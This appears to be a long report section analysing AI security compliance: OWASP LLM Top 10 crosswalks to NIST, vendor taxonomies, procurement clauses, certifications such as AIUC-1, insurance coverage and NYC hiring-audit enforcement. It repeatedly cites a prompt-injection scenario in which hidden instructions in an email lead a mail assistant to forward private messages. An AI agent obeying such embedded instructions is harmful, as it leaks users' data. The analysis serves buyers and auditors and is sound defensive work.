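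GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats an inaccurate match that misrepresents a legal or compliance duty as a security problem. Users can report it the same way they would report a flaw in the code, and few vendors offer anything similar.

### From one short reply to "NIST aligned"

A compliance claim may go well beyond the evidence behind it. In a hypothetical case, a supplier runs the Promptfoo test that asks a chatbot to repeat the word "company" forever. The chatbot stops after 600 characters, so it passes. The scanner files the result under Unbounded Consumption, which a crosswalk matches to NIST's Information Security risk. The supplier's marketing team then writes "NIST aligned" on the website, where a buyer may later notice it.

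Suppose NIST's Information Security risk covers 200 ways to fail, Unbounded Consumption accounts for ten of them, and the test detects one. The supplier has then tested for 0.5% of one of NIST's twelve risks. Each step could look reasonable to the person who took it, because the scanner listed the test under the right category, the crosswalk matched that category to the closest NIST risk, and the marketing team used a phrase with no fixed meaning.

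The crosswalk project's web app can combine most of these steps. In the April version, users ticked the frameworks they followed, saw a coverage score and uploaded results from garak or other tools "to validate" it. The highest of three grades, "Tool-Validated", required evidence for at least 20 of the 41 entries, so a company could earn it with no evidence for more than half of them. Guilherme Junior also counted compliance reports as evidence. If these included the reports that the project generates from its own matches, a company could validate its score with the crosswalk's own output. The app does label scores that rest only on ticked boxes as "Self-Assessed", a distinction that many sales pages lack.

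Real vendors use language much like the invented supplier's. Palo Alto Networks' *Complying with OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and NIST AI 600-1* tells readers they need security that "complies with standards like" these two documents. Neither document has requirements that a product could meet or fail. CyberSaint correctly states that OWASP's lists are not compliance frameworks, but adds that they "map cleanly" into NIST's framework. That claim is hard to reconcile with seven OWASP entries matching a single NIST risk and five NIST risks matching no entry.

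The consultancy dig8ital matched the 2025 list to SP 800-53 in *OWASP LLM Top 10 → NIST 800-53* (2026), subtitled "Your Controls Already Cover This". The subtitle is partly right, because limiting an account's access is an old control that works well against excessive permissions. However, a company may apply that control to all its staff and still give its mail assistant an account that can read, send and delete everything. The table can show which control would help, but someone still has to check whether the company applied it to the assistant.

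### Cisco's and IBM's taxonomies

Two large companies have responded to the number of competing lists by publishing their own taxonomies, which link to the existing ones. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sort attacks into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. They criticise OWASP's lists for stopping at ten risks, giving little detail on how attacks work, and being "difficult to operationalize from a mitigating controls perspective".

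The criticism is partly fair. Australia's signals agency, for example, replaced its advice on the Top 10 with narrower controls. But OWASP recommends remedies for each risk, and those for Excessive Agency are concrete enough for an engineer to carry out. Cisco has the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues write that organisations can map each objective to specific controls, but concede that their first release doesn't fully include that mapping.

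Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers find the free lists inadequate and adopt its vocabulary. In its report, Cisco grades five groups of frameworks on seven points, and only its own gets full marks. It gives OWASP a "No" for coverage of attacks that use images, audio or video. That grade is out of date, because OWASP's 2026 entry on Prompt Injection covers instructions hidden in images and audio, according to Respan.

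Cisco's finer categories solve some of the problems with OWASP's list. Cisco separates jailbreaks from prompt injection, and model theft from attacks that cause outages or run up costs. It also lists 25 types of harmful content, including weapons information, hate speech and child abuse, which fill three of the five gaps between OWASP's list and NIST's. A crosswalk that matches categories by name might pair another of the 25, "Environmental Harm", with NIST's Environmental Impacts, but Cisco's category covers what a model writes, while NIST's covers the resources that AI consumes.

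Each OWASP code kept one meaning within an edition, but some of Cisco's codes have two meanings within the same report. The report's discussion of the EU's AI Act uses OB-005 for "System Manipulation" and links it to the Act's article on accuracy and cybersecurity. In the appendix, OB-005 is "Persistence", which covers planting malicious content in an agent's memory or settings. Similarly, AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the main text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. A customer who used the appendix to build tests for the Act could easily test for the wrong thing.

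IBM concentrates more on the links between lists. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by whether they arise in a model's inputs, while it runs, in its outputs, or outside the technology. A companion set of free tools connects IBM's risks to those of OWASP, NIST, MIT and others, and to tests and remedies. IBM, too, has a commercial interest, because it sells AI governance software. But the tools store their links in a standard format that can record whether a match is exact, close, broader or narrower, which users need to know to judge whether a chain of matches is valid.

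A reader of the atlas may not see that information. IBM's page on Hallucination lists only two "Related Risks", "LLM09: Overreliance" from version 1.1 of OWASP's list and NIST's Confabulation. Stating the version is useful because LLM09 now means Misinformation. The page credits Confabulation to the AI Risk Management Framework, although the risk comes from the generative AI profile.

A company that followed the links from an old Overreliance finding through Hallucination would arrive at Confabulation, but NIST puts over-reliance under Human-AI Configuration. Each link makes sense by itself, because confabulation is NIST's word for hallucination and hallucinations hurt people who over-rely on a model. Bagehorn and colleagues also use NIST's suggested actions as remedies, so the wrong category could lead the company to the wrong remedy.

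## Procurement questionnaires, certificates and insurance

A mislabelled risk does little harm until someone relies on the label to buy, certify or insure a product. By then the label is in a questionnaire, contract, certificate or insurance policy, and its exact wording determines what the supplier has to prove.

### Risk lists in purchasing and audit texts

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a detailed attempt to turn AI risks into controls an auditor can check. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), it has 247 controls and a 320-question questionnaire, which suppliers can use to assess themselves and buyers can use to assess suppliers.

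The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) refer to OWASP's work by three names. Under the guidelines, auditors should check a company's security baseline against the "OWASP AI Top 10", its development practices against the "OWASP AI/LLM Top 10" and its testing against a security standard such as the "OWASP LLM Top 10". The guidelines don't specify an edition for any of these, and the first name could equally mean OWASP's list for AI agents. The alliance released the guidelines on 22 June 2026, six weeks before OWASP replaced its LLM list, so an auditor who followed the same instruction in June and in September would have used two different lists.

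The Cloud Security Alliance does date some of its other references, such as the mappings to "NIST AI 600-1 (2024)" and "ISO 42001:2023" that came with its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025). But dated references can also become outdated. The new auditing guidelines cite version 4.0.1 of the alliance's own cloud controls, although Bregkou writes that the matrix now matches version 4.1.

One control in the guidelines, on checking a model's output, uses the 2023 name "insecure output handling" and presents output checks as protection against excessive agency. But a company could satisfy this control with a good filter and still have a mail assistant that can send anything to anyone. The next control, on agents, is much better. Auditors ask for a list of each agent's roles, the interfaces it can call and the actions it may take, then check that technical limits enforce the list and that users confirm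 sensitive actions. Although the control doesn't mention OWASP, it addresses all three of OWASP's causes of excessive agency.

Naming an edition makes a reference clear, but the reference can go out of date. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* refer developers to version 1.1 of the list, from 2023, which is two editions old. In the references to the UK government's AI security guide, the OWASP link goes to the project's home page, whose contents change with each edition, and the NIST link goes to the 2023 taxonomy of attacks, which NIST has since replaced. A buyer can avoid both problems by naming an edition and requiring a review of the clause when a new edition appears.

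Some government buyers ask for information that a risk list doesn't cover. In December 2025, the White House budget office set out what federal agencies should learn from suppliers of LLMs. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists test results on a model's bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy as part of that information. A model could do well on all four and still follow instructions in an email from a stranger.

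Jailbreak tests usually count a refusal as a pass. But under the *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, drafted by the US government's purchasing agency, GSA, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier that trained its model to refuse more often might improve its scan results but break this clause.

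Under the Australian government's model clauses, the seller of a custom-built AI system must make it meet the buyer's "intended use" and written requirements, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. This wording doesn't depend on OWASP's numbering. If a buyer specified an assistant that reads and summarises mail but never sends it, a plug-in that can send mail would breach the requirement, and nobody would need to decide which risk category it belonged to. The clause depends on the buyer's description, though, and a buyer who has never heard of excessive agency probably won't think to exclude sending.

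### Certifying a management system and testing a product

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An accredited outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. A product test, by contrast, measures how a particular system behaves when someone attacks it.

The result of a certification audit can easily differ from the security of the product. Suppose a software company assesses the risks of its mail assistant, records that a malicious email could make it forward private messages, names a manager who accepts that risk and schedules a review for next year. An auditor could find the management system in good order even though the assistant can still be made to forward private messages. Another company might have no policies at all but sell an assistant that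 can only read mail. It would fail the audit, although its assistant couldn't forward anything.

A buyer can still learn from a certificate, but not from a scan, that the company has a management system in which someone's job is to notice when the assistant gains a new function. Without such a system, a company may add a "send" button next month and never test it.

RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a consultancy's guide, describes vendors who are asked for evidence that a product is safe and point to their ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how they manage AI and not how a particular product performs. RockCyber says this is where buyers "get fooled most often" but gives no count, so the claim rests on its own experience. It also warns of the reverse, where a vendor presents a single test result as assurance about how it builds and maintains its products.

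Certifiers are often careful about what a certificate shows. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate "demonstrates the management system exists" and offers the alliance's matrix as a way to show that specific controls are also in place. But the alliance's own labels need careful reading. At Level 1 of its STAR programme, a supplier fills in the questionnaire about itself, and software validates the answers if the supplier wants a further badge, "Valid-AI-ted". The alliance lists a "Level 1 certification" among the rewards, although no third party audits the supplier at this level. A buyer who wants an outside auditor's judgment has to ask for Level 2.

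### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify the AI agent itself. The certification has more than 50 controls in six areas (safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society), according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by Zeltser, a security executive.

Some of the controls require companies to appoint third parties to test for harmful outputs and for outputs beyond the system's scope "at least every three months", according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. The harmful outputs include high-risk advice, bias and deception. The certificate lasts 12 months, but only if the quarterly tests continue, as Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains.

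Quarterly testing is frequent for a certificate, but a supplier that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions between tests. RockCyber notes that a change as small as enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter can make a system much easier to misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

AIUC maps its controls to MITRE ATLAS and to OWASP's separate Top 10 for AI agents. OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AIUC-1* (2026) maps the AIUC-1 standard and the Top 10 to each other and identifies eight priority areas where the standard may need new or broader requirements. One is runtime containment, which limits what an agent can do while it runs. This is close to OWASP's main advice for 2026, so the standard may have thin coverage of the area that matters most for a mail assistant.

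Bregkou compares AIUC-1 with the AI Controls Matrix and finds a similarly mixed result. AIUC-1 fully matches only 70 of the matrix's 247 controls (28%), against 145 (59%) for ISO/IEC 42001, but the alliance rates the alignment of both as "High". Bregkou explains that 97 of the 104 unmatched controls concern areas such as physical security and staffing, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to other certificates. Excluding those 97, AIUC-1 fully matches 47% of the controls. The other seven are real differences, including a control that helps a model separate instructions from data, a defence against prompt injection.

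Some published descriptions of AIUC-1 are already misleading. SoftwareSeni's *OWASP AI Testing Guide* calls it the "OWASP AI Use Case Framework", which makes a private company's standard look like OWASP's. msaleme's *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, a page for an open-source testing tool, advertises "100%" coverage of AIUC-1's security area but lists only four requirements. The four codes run from B001 to B009, so the area probably contains at least five more. The page also claims "15/20 AIUC-1 Requirements", although the standard has more than 50. The 20 may be those that automated tests can address, but a buyer would read the fraction as three-quarters of the standard.

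A certificate also covers only what the supplier put forward. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, a company that offers the certification, advertises evidence that a client's agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". That may be fair for the agent the auditors examined, but the certificate doesn't cover the same agent once a customer connects it to a different mailbox with wider permissions.

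Zeltser's biggest concern is AIUC's mixture of roles. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that earn them. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's staff help clients fix gaps before testing their products. Outside firms collect the evidence and write the audit reports, but the supplier chooses the firm. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before 2008, whose income came from the companies they rated.

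AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money on claims if they certified bad agents. That is a good argument if AIUC bears the losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, a study of the AI insurance market by Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that sells and underwrites policies for other insurers. Those insurers usually pay most of the claims. AIUC could still lose income and backers if losses were heavy, so it has some incentive to be strict, but probably a weaker one than its founders suggest.

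### What insurers advertise

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, many of them from OWASP's 2025 LLM list and its list for agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They assigned each of the 1,430 pairings to one of four categories. Coverage is "affirmative" if the insurer publicly claims to cover the threat, "excluded" if the insurer has ruled it out, and "silent" if the policy does neither. The fourth category is for pairings where the insurer has no public stance or the threat is irrelevant to the product. Under silent coverage, a law firm whose AI assistant forwarded clients' mail after a prompt injection might claim on an ordinary cyber policy and then have to argue over whether the injection counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer.

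The study found 243 affirmative pairings, 127 silent ones, 91 exclusions and 969 with no position. The table shows the counts for five threats from the full matrix.

| Threat | Affirmative | Silent | Excluded | No position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 8 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 8 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Tool misuse or excessive agency | 7 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Model extraction (cloning) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
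| Attacks that run up the bill | 0 | 4 | 0 | 22 |

OWASP's Unbounded Consumption category includes both model cloning and usage that runs up a company's bill. Six products are sold as covering cloning, but none is sold as covering the bill. A broker who told a client that a policy covers Unbounded Consumption could therefore be right about cloning but wrong about the bill, which is the threat more likely to affect a small company.

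How a risk is described also matters. Seven products are presented as covering excessive agency, but none clearly includes or excludes the lethal trifecta, Willison's check for data theft. The assistant in OWASP's example fits both descriptions. Leung and colleagues argue that the sensible response to the trifecta is to change the system's design before looking for insurance.

The study shows what insurers advertise, but it can't show what they would pay. The researchers worked from public material and rarely had the actual policies. They recorded a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they treat their total as an upper limit. They also counted general phrases such as "AI Agent Failure" if these could plausibly include a threat, which favours vague marketing. AIUC's policy has the broadest recorded coverage, with 44 of the 55 threats. Munich Re's guarantee of a model's performance,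 which the researchers describe as narrower but more precise, has 12.

The count of 127 "silent" pairings has a different weakness, because it doesn't separate unclear policies from thin evidence. Three people coded each pairing, and they often chose "silent" as the cautious answer when they couldn't settle a disagreement or when their only evidence was a single report in the trade press. Exclusions may be undercounted too. The researchers recorded only three threats under a set of standard US exclusions for generative AI, but they say a broad reading of the wording could exclude many more.

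Insurance could in principle correct bad labels, because an insurer that trusts a poor test will eventually lose money. Leung and colleagues report that some insurers already use AIUC-1 and the OWASP and MITRE catalogues as evidence when they assess clients. But no insurer has published a detailed claims history for a specialised AI product, so outsiders can't check whether companies with better test results make fewer claims. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, four of the researchers found little relation between how often a threat occurs and how many products cover it. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, although no incident involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may go unreported, since a model that slowly gets worse rarely produces a single event to record.

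### Who writes the lists and who sells against them

Many of the people who shape OWASP's list work for companies that sell protection against the risks on it. Steve Wilson, the LLM list's founder, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. Palo Alto Networks contributes to the list and sells products for complying with it. In September 2026, OWASP announced that four vendors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, had become sponsors of the project that produces the list. It also announced an expanded AI Security Solutions Directory, which the project publishes to help buyers understand the market for such products.

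None of this shows that a sponsor has bought a category or a rank. It is more likely that vendors' employees influence the ranking by voting for the risks they see at work. Someone who sells defences against prompt injection every day will see a lot of it and may honestly vote for it, and votes made up three-quarters of the 2026 ranking. OWASP could help readers judge this influence by publishing how vendors' employees voted and how everyone else did.

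The best reply to this worry is that vendors hold much of the expertise. Their staff attack real systems and can describe in detail what works, so a list written without them would probably be worse. The process is also open. According to OWASP, nearly 500 experts contributed to the 2023 edition, more than 125 of them actively, and hundreds contributed to the latest. The 30,000 members mentioned in OWASP's announcement belong to its LinkedIn group, which is a much looser tie. OWASP's advice is also hard to reconcile with a simple account of vendor capture, because its remedies for excessive agency are mostly to remove permissions, which costs a customer nothing.

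The licence in OWASP (2024) lets anyone reuse the list, even commercially, but not in a way that suggests OWASP "endorses you or your use". A vendor can therefore build tests from the list without asking permission, and an advertisement that names the list is not evidence that OWASP has reviewed the product.

Ownership of the testing tools raises a similar question. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions, and would build the scanner's technology into Frontier, its platform for AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo. Many of these companies could end up testing OpenAI's models with OpenAI's own scanner. OpenAI also sells a managed testing service to large companies.

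Both companies say Promptfoo will remain open source, which is a substantial safeguard because anyone can read the tests, compare versions and publish a better one. Open source offers less protection against defaults that happen to suit the owner, because many customers run the ready-made bundle and never check what it leaves out. The acquisition gives buyers a reason to check those defaults, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI has changed any.

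### Reading "covers the OWASP Top 10"

AI Helvetic, a small security firm, includes "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications coverage" in a package of manual attack testing. The phrase is typical of the trade, though AI Helvetic is more restrained than some firms because it doesn't make the claim for its cheaper automated scan. If a law firm is buying a mail assistant and the supplier presents a test report with the same phrase, the law firm could ask five questions.

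1. Which edition did the testers use, and when? Codes without names could come from any of three lists, and a pass for System Prompt Leakage doesn't carry over to the wider entry that replaced it in August 2026.

2. What could the testers see? A chat window isn't enough to check Supply Chain or Data and Model Poisoning. For this purchase, the most important item is the assistant's settings. The testers should have used the permissions that the law firm will use, since a read-only demonstration would pass tests that the real installation might fail.

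3. What did they actually try under each heading? The firm should ask to see at least one test and its pass rule for every entry. Under Excessive Agency, it wants an email containing hidden instructions, followed by a check of whether anything left the mailbox.

4. How often is the detector right? The supplier should have had people label a sample of replies, and should know what share of successful attacks the software missed. Where people judged every reply, the firm can ask how often two of them agreed.

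5. Which entries, or parts of entries, did nobody test? "None" is the least believable answer, because effective coverage of all ten risks would take files, billing settings and supplier records that few testers get. The law firm may not care that nobody tried to clone the model. If nobody tested permissions, it can ask for that test or take away the assistant's right to send mail.

A small supplier may be unable to answer all five. RockCyber suggests that the buyer then record each gap as an accepted risk, with a named owner and the events that would trigger a reassessment, so that nobody ticks the box without evidence.

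## Interviews, compliance studies and cases on third-party audits

Many buyers never ask suppliers such questions because they expect an outside auditor to have asked them. An audit can deserve that trust, but it can also make a product look safer than the evidence supports. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this audit-washing in their German Marshall Fund paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They name three conditions that encourage it: the audit's scope is unsettled, auditors have no common standard, and the auditor depends on the company it audits.

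People who work in AI auditing describe similar conditions in interviews. Rarer evidence comes from New York City, where a local law requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software, and researchers have read them.

### Interviews with auditors

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write technical standards or train auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States ran the study jointly. Interviewees broadly agreed that auditors should check a developer's claims about performance and risk, and that they need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should certify auditors.

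The interviewees were also divided over standards. Some wanted them to make clear what an auditor should examine, while others had found that standards limit an audit and its results. A standard can do both. For example, one that requires auditors to check an AI agent's permissions stops a careless auditor from skipping them, but a client could also use it to refuse any request it doesn't cover. The fifteen interviews can't show how common each view is.

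Groves, Winecoff and Bogen define third-party assurance as the work of reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, such as those a government might appoint. They class an auditor hired by the company as a second party, but acknowledge that the line is often unclear and that people call both kinds "independent". By this definition, a certificate that a supplier has paid for is second-party work.

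UK regulators had heard related complaints a year earlier, when the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which several of them coordinate, interviewed companies that sell AI assurance. The DRCF didn't publish the number of interviews. According to its report *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), providers said there was no agreed definition of which services count as AI assurance. Larger firms were more likely to run a full technical audit, while smaller ones often did a more hands-off review of how the client manages AI. Two suppliers could therefore both advertise that an outside firm had assured their chatbot, even if only one of those firms had tested the chatbot itself.

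Providers also struggled to access clients' systems and data, especially when the client had bought the AI from another company. Some dealt with this by seconding staff to the client or by requiring access in the procurement contract. A law firm buying a mail assistant could use its contract to require the supplier to let an auditor see the assistant's settings.

Many providers offer to fix the weaknesses they find. This is convenient for the client, but a firm that designed the fix has a reason to judge it leniently at the next audit. Providers also told the DRCF that standards without enforceable rules could turn assurance into a "tokenistic" exercise, though they have a commercial interest in this view because stricter rules would bring them customers.

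The foreword to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in this market, puts their combined contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024, and forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to AI adoption fall. The introduction cites a November 2024 estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms. The roadmap doesn't explain the difference, and any count depends on what qualifies as assurance, which the providers couldn't agree on.

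The roadmap lists four barriers: unclear quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information, and too little joint research on new testing methods. On quality, the government concedes that buyers can't easily judge auditors' certificates. None of these certificates comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

The government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Best practice is still emerging, so certifying a method could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and there are too few standards for accrediting firms. A consortium will first write a voluntary code of ethics, work out which skills auditors need, and list the information they require from clients.

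That order makes sense for improving quality and skills, but it does less to give auditors access to information. The government will only "explore levers" later to get clients to share it. Even a well-trained auditor has to guess what a mail assistant is allowed to do if they can't see its settings.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. An auditor counts as independent if it has no financial stake in the employer or the tool, even though the employer hires the auditor.

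The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

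US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law has no such threshold. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law does not require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Employers also decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those made by people, so two employers could use the same software in slightly different ways and only one would need an audit.

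In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how this worked for job seekers. In the autumn of 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers about anything the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
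|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Students found no published audit for 95% of employers, but the study can't determine how many of those employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have made its audit too hard for the students to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

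Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a bad ratio had good reason not to publish, because the ratio could be used in a discrimination suit for much more than the city's fine, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

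Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 employers commission audits and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 40% of the employers with good results publish them but only 4% of the others do, the public sees 20 good audits and two bad ones. A reader would think 91% of the tools were fine, when the true figure is 50%. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers published selectively, but they found that one had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8.

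In the companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners after sending 42 invitations. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors found it very hard to get data from employers and vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, so the interviews may overrepresent people unhappy with the law.

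### Random scores and missing applicants

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits by 11 auditors in 44 reports. A single report often covered several tools or types of job.

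About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the law allows when an employer doesn't have enough records. Some of this data had little to do with hiring. In at least one case, the auditor used a standard programming function to generate random scores for applicants.

Random scores can easily produce a good result. If the function ignores an applicant's group, about half of every large group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 however the real tool treats applicants. Of the cases in the New York record, this one comes closest to certifying a product that nobody tested. The auditor didn't necessarily break the law, since the city's rules define test data as any data that isn't historical.

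In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a tool from their audit company, Eticas, that automates the law's tests. They list the reliability of the data among the problems they met. That warning is fair, because a program can calculate the ratio between two selection rates even if the applicants in the data are made up.

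Even with real records, most audits had gaps. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and a few lacked this information for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

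highest possible selection rate = (known selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose 40 of 100 women advanced, the men's rate was 50%, and another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. The reported impact ratio would be 0.8. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40 ÷ 150) to 60% (90 ÷ 150), depending on how many of the 50 advanced. The true impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

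Under this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers agree the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%, which is still a large share for a document that an employer might present as proof of fairness.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, while the earlier *Null Compliance* found only nine such ratios out of 386. These findings are compatible because the first counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they fall at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one low ratio. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that 98% of its ratios met the four-fifths rule, even if half of its customers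 had a report with a possible sign of discrimination.

Auditors also applied the formula differently. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Some auditors had left certain groups out when they chose the highest rate. If auditors differ on a one-sentence definition that involves only division, they probably have even more room to differ on vaguer tests.

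Some companies claimed far more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but its public report didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it didn't know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. These cases closely fit the definition of audit-washing, although the researchers didn't establish whether anyone meant to mislead.

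### How the city enforced the law

New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the comptroller examined whether the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had an effective system for enforcing the law. The comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI carries out many of the audits the law requires and DLA Piper advises employers, so both firms could gain business from stricter enforcement.

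The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If the department's one problem was among them, it had caught at most 6%. Some of the 17 might not count as violations on closer inspection, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. DLA Piper reports that the department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

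The department relied on complaints to find violations, but complaints often didn't reach it. When the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators misrouted 75% of the calls. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024. An applicant would have needed to suspect that a hidden tool was covered by the law and then get a complaint through the hotline, so the lack of complaints is very weak evidence that employers were complying.

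The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could matter most, because an inspector can check a published audit for the required tables but has to see the tool in use to know whether the employer was right to call it exempt.

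### From hiring tools to language models

The New York law deals with discrimination in hiring, and its auditors did not have to test chatbots against malicious emails. Some of its problems still apply to other AI audits. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. An auditor of a mail assistant likewise has to choose between testing the language model alone and testing the complete application, including its mailbox.

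Null compliance also applies to AI security. When a supplier shows no outside audit, a buyer can't tell whether it failed one, kept the result private or never commissioned one. Certification of AI agents is voluntary, so a buyer can learn even less from its absence than from a missing audit in New York.

The calculation for missing applicants also applies to tests of language models. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 hostile prompts, but the application crashes during 100 of them. If nine of the other 900 succeed, the tester might report a success rate of 1%. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the 100 lost attacks would have succeeded, to 10.9%, if all of them would have. Readers can't see this uncertainty if the report omits the crashes, just as they can't when an audit omits applicants of unknown sex.

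Audits of hiring tools differ from security tests of chatbots in other ways too. New York prescribed a formula for its hiring audits, so anyone with the raw counts can check the auditor's sums. No law prescribes a formula for deciding whether an attack on a chatbot succeeded, and the experiments on scanners showed that two evaluators can disagree on most of the replies in a category. Hiring audits can also use records of how a tool treated past applicants, while a security test has to anticipate attackers, who can change their methods once they learn what the auditor tried.

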